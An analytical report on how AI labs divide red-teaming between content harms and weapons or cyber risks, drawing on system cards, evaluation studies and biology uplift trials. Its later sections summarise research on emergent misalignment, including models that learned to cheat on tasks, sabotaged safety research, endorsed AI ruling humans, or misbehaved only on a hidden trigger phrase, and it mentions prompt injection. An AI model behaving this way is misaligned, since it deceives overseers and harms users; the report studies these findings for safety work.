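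Quick response works less well for bias. A job applicant who gets a poor reference from an AI system cannot see what the system would have written about somebody else, so she has nothing to report. Finding the bias requires comparing many replies, which a lab can do before release. Quick response also needs a way to report incidents. The same report examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing information about incidents and near misses.

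### Amazon's outside testers

The companies that labs hire for red-teaming have specialised too. Amazon's (2025) technical report on its Nova models describes four outside partners, three of which worked only on CBRN risks.

| Partner | Subject | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence | Hate speech, political misinformation, extremism and other topics | Wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories |
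| Deloitte | Biological | Asked 30 questions and judged the answers for accuracy and usefulness to an attacker |
| Carnegie Mellon's Gomes Group | Chemical | Ran automated tests on 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, and tried to get help with buying and mixing chemicals |
| Nemesys Insights | Radiological and nuclear | Had eight experts, in two teams, plan two attacks over six hours; also ran uplift studies |

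Deloitte's specialists probed further wherever one of the 30 answers looked worrying, so the difference between 9,700 prompts and 30 questions does not mean that Amazon cared more about hate speech. The Gomes Group used 1,810 prompts in just one of its automated tests, which shows that tests outside the content category can also use many prompts.

ActiveFence worked on content, but some of its prompts also tried to manipulate the model's behaviour or extract sensitive information, which Microsoft would call security. The clearer division is between ActiveFence, a general firm with more than 150 specialists, and the three groups with rare scientific or operational knowledge. Amazon could hire all four without creating separate departments.

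Because Amazon hired four partners, it is responsible for combining their results. It used their feedback while developing the models, but it describes no exchange of findings between the four in its account of the outside testing. If ActiveFence found a way around the model's refusals, the biologists at Deloitte would know about it only if Amazon told them. Amazon's own red team was in a position to pass on such methods, because it tested all of the company's risk categories, from fairness to security, with more than 300 attack techniques.

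The Nova report also reveals a mistake in the compliance scores. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no credit for external red-teaming because they found "no relevant evidence", but on another item they note that Amazon reports external red-teaming without giving the results. Correcting the mistake would give Amazon two of the three red-teaming items instead of one, and raise the average red-teaming score for all 16 companies from about 35 to 37.5 per cent.

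### Did outside demand cause the split?

Most of these outside rules came too late to have caused the split in the labs' red-teaming. OpenAI and Anthropic had separate teams by June 2024, before Britain and the United States renamed their institutes and before SB 53 or the European code existed. Even the Seoul summit came after OpenAI had set up Preparedness.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are a more plausible cause, because Anthropic announced its national-security programme five days later and OpenAI announced Preparedness that October. But it seems more likely that the government took its list of red-teaming subjects from the labs than the reverse. Anthropic had already spent six months on its biology trial, and OpenAI's exercise on GPT-4 had covered weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias before the government listed them. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White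 House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), published just after the companies signed, observed that many AI companies already practised red-teaming.

The commitments put both kinds of testing on one list, so they would also have been an odd reason to separate the two. Their call for specialised testing with independent experts may have encouraged separate teams, but neither lab is known to have given that as its reason.

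Outside demand has probably helped to keep the division in place since then. Amazon explicitly links its use of outside testers to the White House commitments. A lab that works with CAISI needs staff who can discuss weapons and hacking with government specialists, and one covered by SB 53 needs somebody to assess catastrophic risk. A joint team could meet both needs, but a manager who already has a national-security team has little reason to break it up while officials keep asking for its work.

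## What labs publish on each kind of risk, and what staff say

Officials press labs mainly on weapons and hacking, which gives labs a reason to report less on bias and abuse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much developers publish about social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, such as peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported results for both their own models and other companies'.

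The study covers seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Red teams deal mainly with bias and sensitive content. The costs and working conditions are still a useful comparison because a lab can report them without a red team.

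The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context. For costs, they adapted the scale to credit details such as hardware or energy use.

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. The gap appeared on all seven subjects in a regression that controlled for differences between developers and countries. Outsiders' evaluations had roughly 9 to 106 times the odds of a higher score, depending on the subject.

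But the comparison favours outsiders. A release report scores 0 on every subject it leaves out, whereas the researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper with no evaluation of bias would seldom have entered the study as a source on bias. Readers do learn more about bias from academics than from labs, but the gap doesn't mean that outsiders are three times as thorough when both run a test.

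The 0.77 figure also seems to include reports that developers published after release. For release reports alone, academic developers averaged highest, also at 0.77, while companies and non-profits averaged 0.56 and government bodies 0.36. The average across all 186 release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures, is about 0.56.

### Bias reporting fell further than sensitive content

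The quarterly figures also show how reporting changed. The table combines them into years, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Year of release | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

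Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies, though some of the fall could also come from new developers who never reported much. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. Reporting on bias then recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest level since early 2023, but that quarter had only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could have caused the rise.

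Trends in other subjects weaken the case that the split caused the drop in bias reporting between 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI and Anthropic were building their national-security teams at the time. Environmental reporting fell much further, and red teams never did that work. If national-security work had taken resources from content-harm work, we would expect reporting on sensitive content to have fallen about as far as reporting on bias, since both belong to the same track. It fell less, and sensitive content was, on average, the subject that developers and outsiders reported most consistently.

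Ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers gave other reasons when the researchers interviewed them in September 2025. One interviewee at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the political climate of the time, it was "something we downplay". Another said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations for it exist. A third said that companies stay silent about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

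Toxic content, by contrast, is already part of companies' risk management because it can damage their reputation. The interviewee who talked about downplaying bias described sensitive content as "heavily prioritized", especially at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Another said it is also easier to define and measure. On these accounts, the important division is within content harms, between those that embarrass a company and those that are harder to see or politically awkward.

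Nobody quoted in the paper blames weapons testing for the decline. That is only weak evidence against displacement, since ten people cannot represent the whole industry and an employee may not know why a budget changed. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the study, but they applied the same scoring procedure to all of them.

The study has a more basic limit: Reuel and colleagues scored what developers published and did not judge the quality of the tests. A lab could have tested for bias as much as ever and stopped publishing the results. The researchers also reviewed joint evaluations with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. The study therefore has no measure of weapons reporting to compare with the decline in bias reporting, and cannot show that attention moved from bias to weapons.

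### Two system cards from September 2026

System cards that cover both tracks allow a direct comparison. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Two cards cannot represent the industry, especially since both companies are among those that publish most about severe risks. For Anthropic, the table uses the card's executive summary and the model announcement.

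| Lab and track | Tests named | Outside testers named | Stated effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content harms | Difficult conversations from real use, signs of self-harm or violence, users under 18, harmful requests with images | None in the section on these tests | Models should meet a "safety bar", with no stated consequence for missing it |
| OpenAI, national security | Capability tests under the Preparedness Framework, obedience to restrictions, whether monitors can catch misbehaviour | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Some alignment tests can block use inside the company |
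| Anthropic, content harms | Usage policy, child safety, mental health, elections, political bias | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Anthropic, national security | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, AI research and development | METR and Frontier Design, named for the release as a whole | Results help decide which safeguards the model needs |

The two kinds of risk differ most clearly in the outside testers that labs name. Apollo Research and Britain's institute tested Astra's alignment, meaning whether it stays within the limits people set for it. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks, on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an assistant. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic names METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own. For content harms, OpenAI mentions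 human red-teaming but credits no outside organisation in the section on those results.

Outside testing gives critics independent evidence for disputing a lab's judgment. A few days before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. thezvi used this estimate to challenge Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous research, though the estimate concerned a different internal model and so doesn't settle the matter. Outsiders would need to run their own tests to get independent evidence on Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 was about as good as Opus 5 on child safety.

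Both kinds of test can have large or small samples. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and found about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour for Astra as for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's stand-in projects for weapons research used far smaller samples. For Mythos 5.2, 16 people worked on the virus project and another 16 on one about rare earths. In the rare-earths group, 14 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

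OpenAI's main content test, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. In describing the test, OpenAI explains how it chose the conversations but does not say how many there are. It built the set around cases that earlier models handled badly, because those models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore do not measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers cannot work out from the results how many people the remaining failures will affect.

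The OpenAI card also devotes different amounts of space to each kind of risk. Going by its contents pages, the main content tests take up about six pages, or about 13 with jailbreaks, health advice and factual errors included. Alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning take up about 51, not counting the chapter on weapons, hacking and self-improvement that follows. The attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier, so a long account of autonomous behaviour was to be expected. Page counts are also a better measure of how much explanation a test needs than of how much work went into it, since a violation rate fits in one row of a table and an unfamiliar experiment on hidden reasoning needs several pages.

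Some of the tests don't belong neatly to either track. OpenAI put prompts about biology, hacking and violence into the same jailbreak test. It also checked how Astra behaves as an agent when someone asks for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, and whether it notices harmful intent that becomes clear only over a whole conversation. By late 2026, then, OpenAI was publishing tests in areas where the gap hypothesis would lead us to expect no published tests, though this doesn't show how well those tests would have caught a real case.

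### Which results can hold a model back

OpenAI links its national-security results to release decisions more explicitly than it does its content results. Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking" alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. For content harms, OpenAI says it tests the model without external filters to make sure its own behaviour meets the safety bar, but doesn't quantify that bar.

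OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has the same structure. Its contents list has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capability, Critical cyber capability, and High capability in AI self-improvement, so the finding for each level has to be yes or no. OpenAI rated the more powerful version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement. It still released the model, with stronger safeguards in response to these ratings.

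One GPT-6.2 result did change the product. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found the new models resisted jailbreaks less well and responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Content teams usually work this way, finding a failure, adjusting the model and then launching. If labs can nearly always add a safeguard instead of delaying a release, the ability to delay may matter less in practice than the cards imply.

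Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 even though it did worse than Opus 5 on some content tests, such as conversations about tracking people. The model's score on election integrity also fell, but within the margin of error. Releasing it may have been right, given that it improved elsewhere, but Anthropic did not say in the summary how large a fall would have been unacceptable. It hasn't given a number for its higher biological threshold either, so the two tracks differ less than the word "threshold" suggests. Still, Anthropic has to announce and defend a verdict on biology, while on surveillance it only reports that the model got worse.

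### Weapons and cyber reports on the same scale

Marking down labs for vague reports on bias would be unfair without checking how detailed their reports on weapons are. Wang and colleagues recorded only whether companies had published red-teaming on each of the White House subjects. As a rough exercise, the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used can be applied to a few weapons and cyber results.

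Anthropic's 2023 account of its biology trial would get about 1, because it leaves out how often the model gave expert-level answers and on which topics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That statement alone would get a 2, because it gives a concrete result but little detail about the requests. The CBRN trial by Gupta and colleagues would get a 3, because it had a control group and a published decision rule.

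The range is therefore as wide as for bias. But a low score on biology is harder to interpret, because a lab may have good reason to withhold the details. Readers can't tell whether a vague biology report comes from a careless test or from a careful one that the lab won't describe.

Labs could still reveal more about their methods without releasing dangerous information. Zhang argues that tests for weapons and cyber misuse routinely fail to specify the imagined attacker, or describe the attacker inconsistently. He wants labs to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. A model may make no difference to a state laboratory but a large difference to a student with a few months to spare, so a result of "no uplift" means little unless the lab says which kind of attacker it had in mind.

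Gupta and colleagues specified much of this for their trial, so a company can evidently describe its attacker in some detail without publishing instructions for an attack. Zhang's work, however, is a master's project that proposes a standard and does not count how many published tests fall short of it.

Zhang also describes a biology test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025, which let anyone download and modify the model. The test covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, did about equally well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Even without the test questions, readers can use these comparisons to judge roughly how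 much the release added to what was already available.

### Who does the testing

We can learn little from published results about the people who produced them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. Of the 15 whose employers the paper gives, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects.

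More than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and none had more than four years. Their average age was 26. Most worked on text models, while only two had tested video models and only two had tested audio models. The specialists who advised Anthropic on biology, by contrast, had decades of experience. American content testers may be more experienced than these participants, but the figures suggest that setting up a team for a subject doesn't by itself provide the expertise that the specialisation hypothesis relies on.

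Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. They also found that organisations marginalised vulnerable testers and seldom designed their tests around the people who would use the product. They attribute these problems to organisational resistance, organisational inertia and "organizational mediocracy" ("mediocracy" normally means rule by the mediocre).

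The researchers chose people who had handled harmful AI content and turned away two whose testing did not concern harm to users, so almost everyone in the sample worked on the content side. If these people missed harms to vulnerable users, they missed them within their own field, and a separate weapons team is not needed to explain it. The gap hypothesis also predicts harms that surface only after release, but these interviews point to a different cause. Better knowledge of users would probably have helped more than merging with the weapons team.

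OpenAI's methods show how labs can partly make up for this, though the remedy can come late. Its tests for users under 18 cover subjects such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and self-harm, and draw on difficult examples from real use. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas. But a test built from real conversations can include a harm only after someone has experienced something like it. To find such problems earlier, a lab would have to study its users before release, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and test throughout development instead of just before launch.

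The interviews are also limited as evidence about American labs, because Chinese companies work under different content rules and the researchers recruited some participants through earlier ones, who may have known people with similar complaints. Still, Ren and colleagues review earlier studies of ethics staff in the technology industry that describe some of the same difficulties. Staff struggle to put ethics first when a launch is close, managers want numbers for things that are hard to count, and reorganisations break up working relationships and cause teams to lose what they have learned. The repeated changes of leadership at OpenAI's Preparedness team suggest that the problem of reorganisations extends well beyond the content track.

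The same earlier studies found that fairness work often falls to volunteers or people from minority groups, brings them little recognition and seldom helps their careers. This is better evidence than a count of published papers that companies rank some harms below others. But fairness work could have low status within a company whether or not the company also tests its models for weapons risks.

### Time and resources

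People on both tracks mention a shortage of time. One company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that designing new ways to measure social harms was "incredibly time consuming", and someone at a non-profit said their organisation lacked the research staff. Another company interviewee said that such evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by law. All three spoke anonymously, so their employers gave no answer.

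Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known complaint by a named employee. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike worked on controlling future systems, which is closer to the national-security track than to content moderation.

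In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months previously. Its sources were mostly unnamed. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time when testing for jailbreaks or measuring violation rates. It saves much less on an uplift trial, where people need days or weeks to attempt a task, and on the search for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

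In these accounts, people who worked on severe risks were also short of time and money, which is evidence against the idea that their work took both away from everyday harms. Competition to launch models quickly would explain the complaints from both groups. Content testers may still have lost more.

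## Experiments on specialist testing and on whether harms separate by subject

Nobody has published an experiment comparing separate teams with a joint one. Some controlled studies do compare different kinds of testers, and others examine whether a fault in one subject leads to harm in another.

### Specialists as judges and as attackers

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a proprietary chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Each tester received a random combination of up to five instructions, such as which rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and which demographic group to target. For hate speech and stereotypes, members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the rest. The researchers also compared the verdicts of judges from the targeted group with those of other judges.

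Judges from the targeted group decided the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. On stereotypes they were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Belonging to the targeted group made no clear difference to the attacks' success. Testers who targeted their own group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule 26 per cent of the time, and outsiders did so 29 per cent of the time. In this study, personal experience changed the verdicts more than it changed what testers could get the chatbot to write. But there was no correct answer to check the verdicts against, so judges from the targeted group may have noticed real harm that others missed or read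 the rule more strictly.

The more recent *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared judges by professional training instead of group membership. Two clinically trained judges and 94 lay American adults assessed a language model's replies to people in distress. Among other things, they looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the person's account of events or of who is to blame. Endorsement can make someone feel supported while strengthening a mistaken belief. The clinically trained judges agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay judges caught only 18 of them. Lay judges also rated replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

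This is evidence for using specialists on the content-harm track, but the two trained judges who set the standard of comparison agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect). Two language models agreed better with the trained judges' average (0.63 and 0.65) than the lay judges did (0.41). A lab might therefore use a few clinicians to check an automated judge instead of putting clinicians on every test.

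Untrained judges can also react to wording instead of danger. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different phrasing. The paper proposes expert review to find the subjects that ordinary judges don't know enough about, which would include cyberattacks and nuclear reactors.

Success rates are much less useful without a comparison group. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attacks, of which 52 (63 per cent) succeeded, but the *STAR* result is a reason to doubt that outsiders would have done worse.

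### Automated testers and the list they work from

Automated attackers usually do better than people when the goal is fixed in advance. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and human attacks on a set of challenges, and the automated ones succeeded more often on most challenges. They did especially well when the solution required systematic search, though people sometimes did better on challenges that needed a new idea.

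Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such contests measure only how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that somebody else wrote, and that a faster automated attacker would not expose gaps in the list. Gaikwad's main precedent is cryptography, where experts spent years testing the mathematics of security systems. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves exploited faulty installations and human procedures, which the experts had not been studying and which their mathematical skill did not help them see.

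The list of harms given to a tester affects the results even when the tester stays the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions to name different harms in more or less detail. They gave all 45 versions to one language model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five models, including a copy of itself. Changing the broad type of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31).

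More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks more successful and sometimes less. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the experiment, attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", and about 5 per cent of the time when they named loss of life or, more narrowly, the manufacture of ricin. The model refuses such requests more firmly, which may be enough to explain the lower rate for ricin. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions worked best across the five models.

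No people took part in the attacks, and human specialists might ignore a badly written brief. But the experiment suggests that two equally skilled teams with different lists would report different weaknesses. It also makes it harder to compare experts with lay testers when the experts get better instructions.

The lists may also have little to do with what goes wrong in ordinary use. Weidinger and colleagues sorted four sets of conversations into 20 topics: their own *STAR* red-teaming conversations, Anthropic's from 2022, those from a public red-teaming contest in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged. Two topics, one covering advice and recommendations and the other covering software and image analysis, made up about 44 per cent of the flagged conversations but less than 1.5 per cent of each red-teaming set.

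Some of the flagged replies were probably just unhelpful, and the *STAR* testers could not upload files as real users could. Still, both detailed and open-ended instructions led testers away from the subjects that users complained about most. In the two open-ended exercises, Anthropic's and the public contest, testers concentrated on malicious requests and personal data. So telling a joint team to look for anything may not be enough to fill a gap in testing.

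### What the biology trial measured

All these studies evaluate text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead tested whether language models helped people do more in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

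The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and work out for themselves which materials to request. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of these tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

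Success rates were low because the tasks were far harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with language models and 19 per cent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its negative main result does not rule out a dangerous effect.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with language models and 55 per cent without. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These figures deserve less weight than the main outcome, because the researchers chose the combined analysis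 after seeing how few people had finished.

A trial like this can reveal problems that an expert could not predict from reading the models' best answers. Virologists know what to ask a model and how to spot a wrong answer, but novices often know neither. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Two-fifths of the participants with model access never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

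*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger ratio for work on a computer than the laboratory trial did. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with an expert comparison, though the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The 4.16 can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.42, because accuracy on a question and success in a laboratory are different outcomes. An AI lab that ran only the computer test could overestimate what a novice would achieve, while relying on the laboratory trial could lead it to underestimate what a skilled user would achieve.

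The laboratory result is also a year old, and several generations of models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that the most capable models could do, especially once other software makes them easier to use.

The researchers randomly assigned access to a model among novices, so the trial does not compare ways of organising testers. A joint team could run the same trial as a specialised one if it had the money, a laboratory and eight weeks. An AI lab doesn't need to run it internally, since this one took place at Active Site, an outside organisation, with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

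The Amazon trial comes closer to showing how specialists should work together. In chemistry, the scientists who marked plans for Gupta and colleagues found no uplift, but those who judged the practical side gave marks close to the threshold for existing plans. So even in national-security testing, experts in one field can miss what experts in another see.

### Faults that spread to other subjects

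Gupta and colleagues concluded that labs must test each field independently because their results differed so much between the four kinds of weapon. Dangerous knowledge seems to be fairly specific to its subject, but research on emergent misalignment suggests that a model's willingness to do harm carries over between subjects.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight questions the researchers selected about other subjects, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

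Some answers said that AI should rule over humans, which is a concern for the national-security track. Others gave ordinary users dangerous advice, which is a content harm. A single training fault therefore caused problems on both tracks.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The code alone therefore did not cause the effect, which apparently depended on the assistant harming someone who trusted it. Unlike a model that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests, the model trained on insecure code still refused most such requests, so it could have passed a content test that counted only refusals.

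In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Its bad behaviour in other subjects also appeared only with that phrase. Testers on either team who did not know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with other kinds of harmful training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The effect appeared in three families of models, including a small model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect.

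These experiments used deliberately bad training data, but Anthropic found something similar in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, which a content team that used only chat tests would have missed.

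Safeguards can also have weaknesses that affect many subjects. Gaikwad gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful prompts in English and in machine translations into five other languages. An automated judge found no unsafe replies in English but 35 (about 9 per cent) among the 375 in the other languages. No native speakers checked the verdicts, and Gaikwad does not break them down by subject. But if a model refuses less reliably in Hindi or Yoruba across subjects, both biologists and child-safety specialists need to know.

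This favours some shared testing. Teams on both tracks could run a common set of tests for deception, hostility and sabotage, both in chat and when the model acts as an agent. They could also tell each other about changes to the training data and ways around refusals. If a coding team discovers that a model has learned to cheat, it should tell the medical-advice testers before they finish their own tests.

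Testing for weapons knowledge and testing for bias take different skills, so the research doesn't imply that the same people should do both. Training on insecure code can make a model more willing to harm users, but it doesn't teach the model virology. Someone has to judge whether the model's answer about a virus is correct and useful to an attacker, and that skill won't help much in comparing how it describes male and female job applicants. Not every fault spreads, as the security-class control showed. The research supports sharing tests of behaviour and information about training, which separate teams can do if their managers allow it.

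### The missing experiment

To test the split itself, researchers would have to assign teams at random and change only how they are organised. Each team might have four weapons or cyber specialists and four content specialists. The two groups would have separate managers, lists and meetings in half of the teams and share them in the other half. Every team would get the same model, money and time. A third arrangement, separate groups with a shared queue for findings, would show whether any benefit of a joint team comes simply from passing on information.

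Specialists would be hard to find. None of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science to red-team language models.

An independent group would plant known harms in the model beforehand. Some would belong clearly to one track, such as a question the model answers correctly only when it is phrased in laboratory jargon. Others would need both tracks, like the stalker's request for a program that checks his former partner's location. The group would need a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. Emergent misalignment makes the planting difficult, because training the model on one fault may create others. The group would have to check the altered model for side effects or confine each fault to particular prompts.

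The separate and joint teams should get instructions with the same style and amount of guidance, although separate lists are part of what the experiment tests. Feffer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (22 per cent, against 14 per cent without). If only the separate teams got examples, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the examples or from how the teams were organised.

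The scoring method could also determine the outcome. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and used automated judges from those papers to score the same replies. Some judges counted anything except a refusal as harmful, while others required that the reply could plausibly cause harm. The judges disagreed enough to change which model looked safer. Scoring could also change which red team looks better, so the researchers should define harm in advance, and specialists who don't know which team made a finding should grade it.

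The experiment should have two main scores, because a single total could hide opposite effects. This follows Gaikwad's proposal to measure testing against a known list of harms separately from the discovery of harms missing from it. The specialisation hypothesis predicts that separate teams will find more of the harms that belong to one track, while the gap hypothesis predicts that they will find fewer of the harms that cross tracks or appear on neither list.

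The experiment would be expensive because each team counts as one observation, however many people are in it. A standard approximation for the number of teams needed in each arrangement is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference that the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation between teams. This gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. Suppose teams typically differ by 15 percentage points in the share of planted harms they find, and the arrangement makes a difference of 10 points. The researchers would need about 36 teams in each of two arrangements, or 576 testers. That is slightly more than the number of novices in the Amazon trial, and these would all have to be specialists. If the difference were 20 points, about nine teams in each arrangement would do, or 144 testers.

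Planted harms are also limited to what the people planting them can imagine. A second version of the experiment would score teams on harms that turn up after release. But a responsible lab would fix whatever the teams found, so those harms would not turn up later and the teams would get no credit for finding them. Researchers could avoid this by testing an open-weight model that is already public, sealing the findings that can be kept secret without endangering anyone, and comparing them with the problems other people report over the next year. Those reports would still be uneven because, as Gaikwad notes, incident databases rely mostly on English-language news.

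## Cases where harms crossed between the two tracks

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest substitute is examining what went wrong, and sometimes right, with real systems. Five questions help sort the cases: did either track have the harm on its list, did anyone test for it before release, who noticed it, who could act on it, and does another cause explain the outcome equally well? A harm on neither list supports the gap hypothesis only if a joint team would probably have caught it.

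### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained about the tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025), and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

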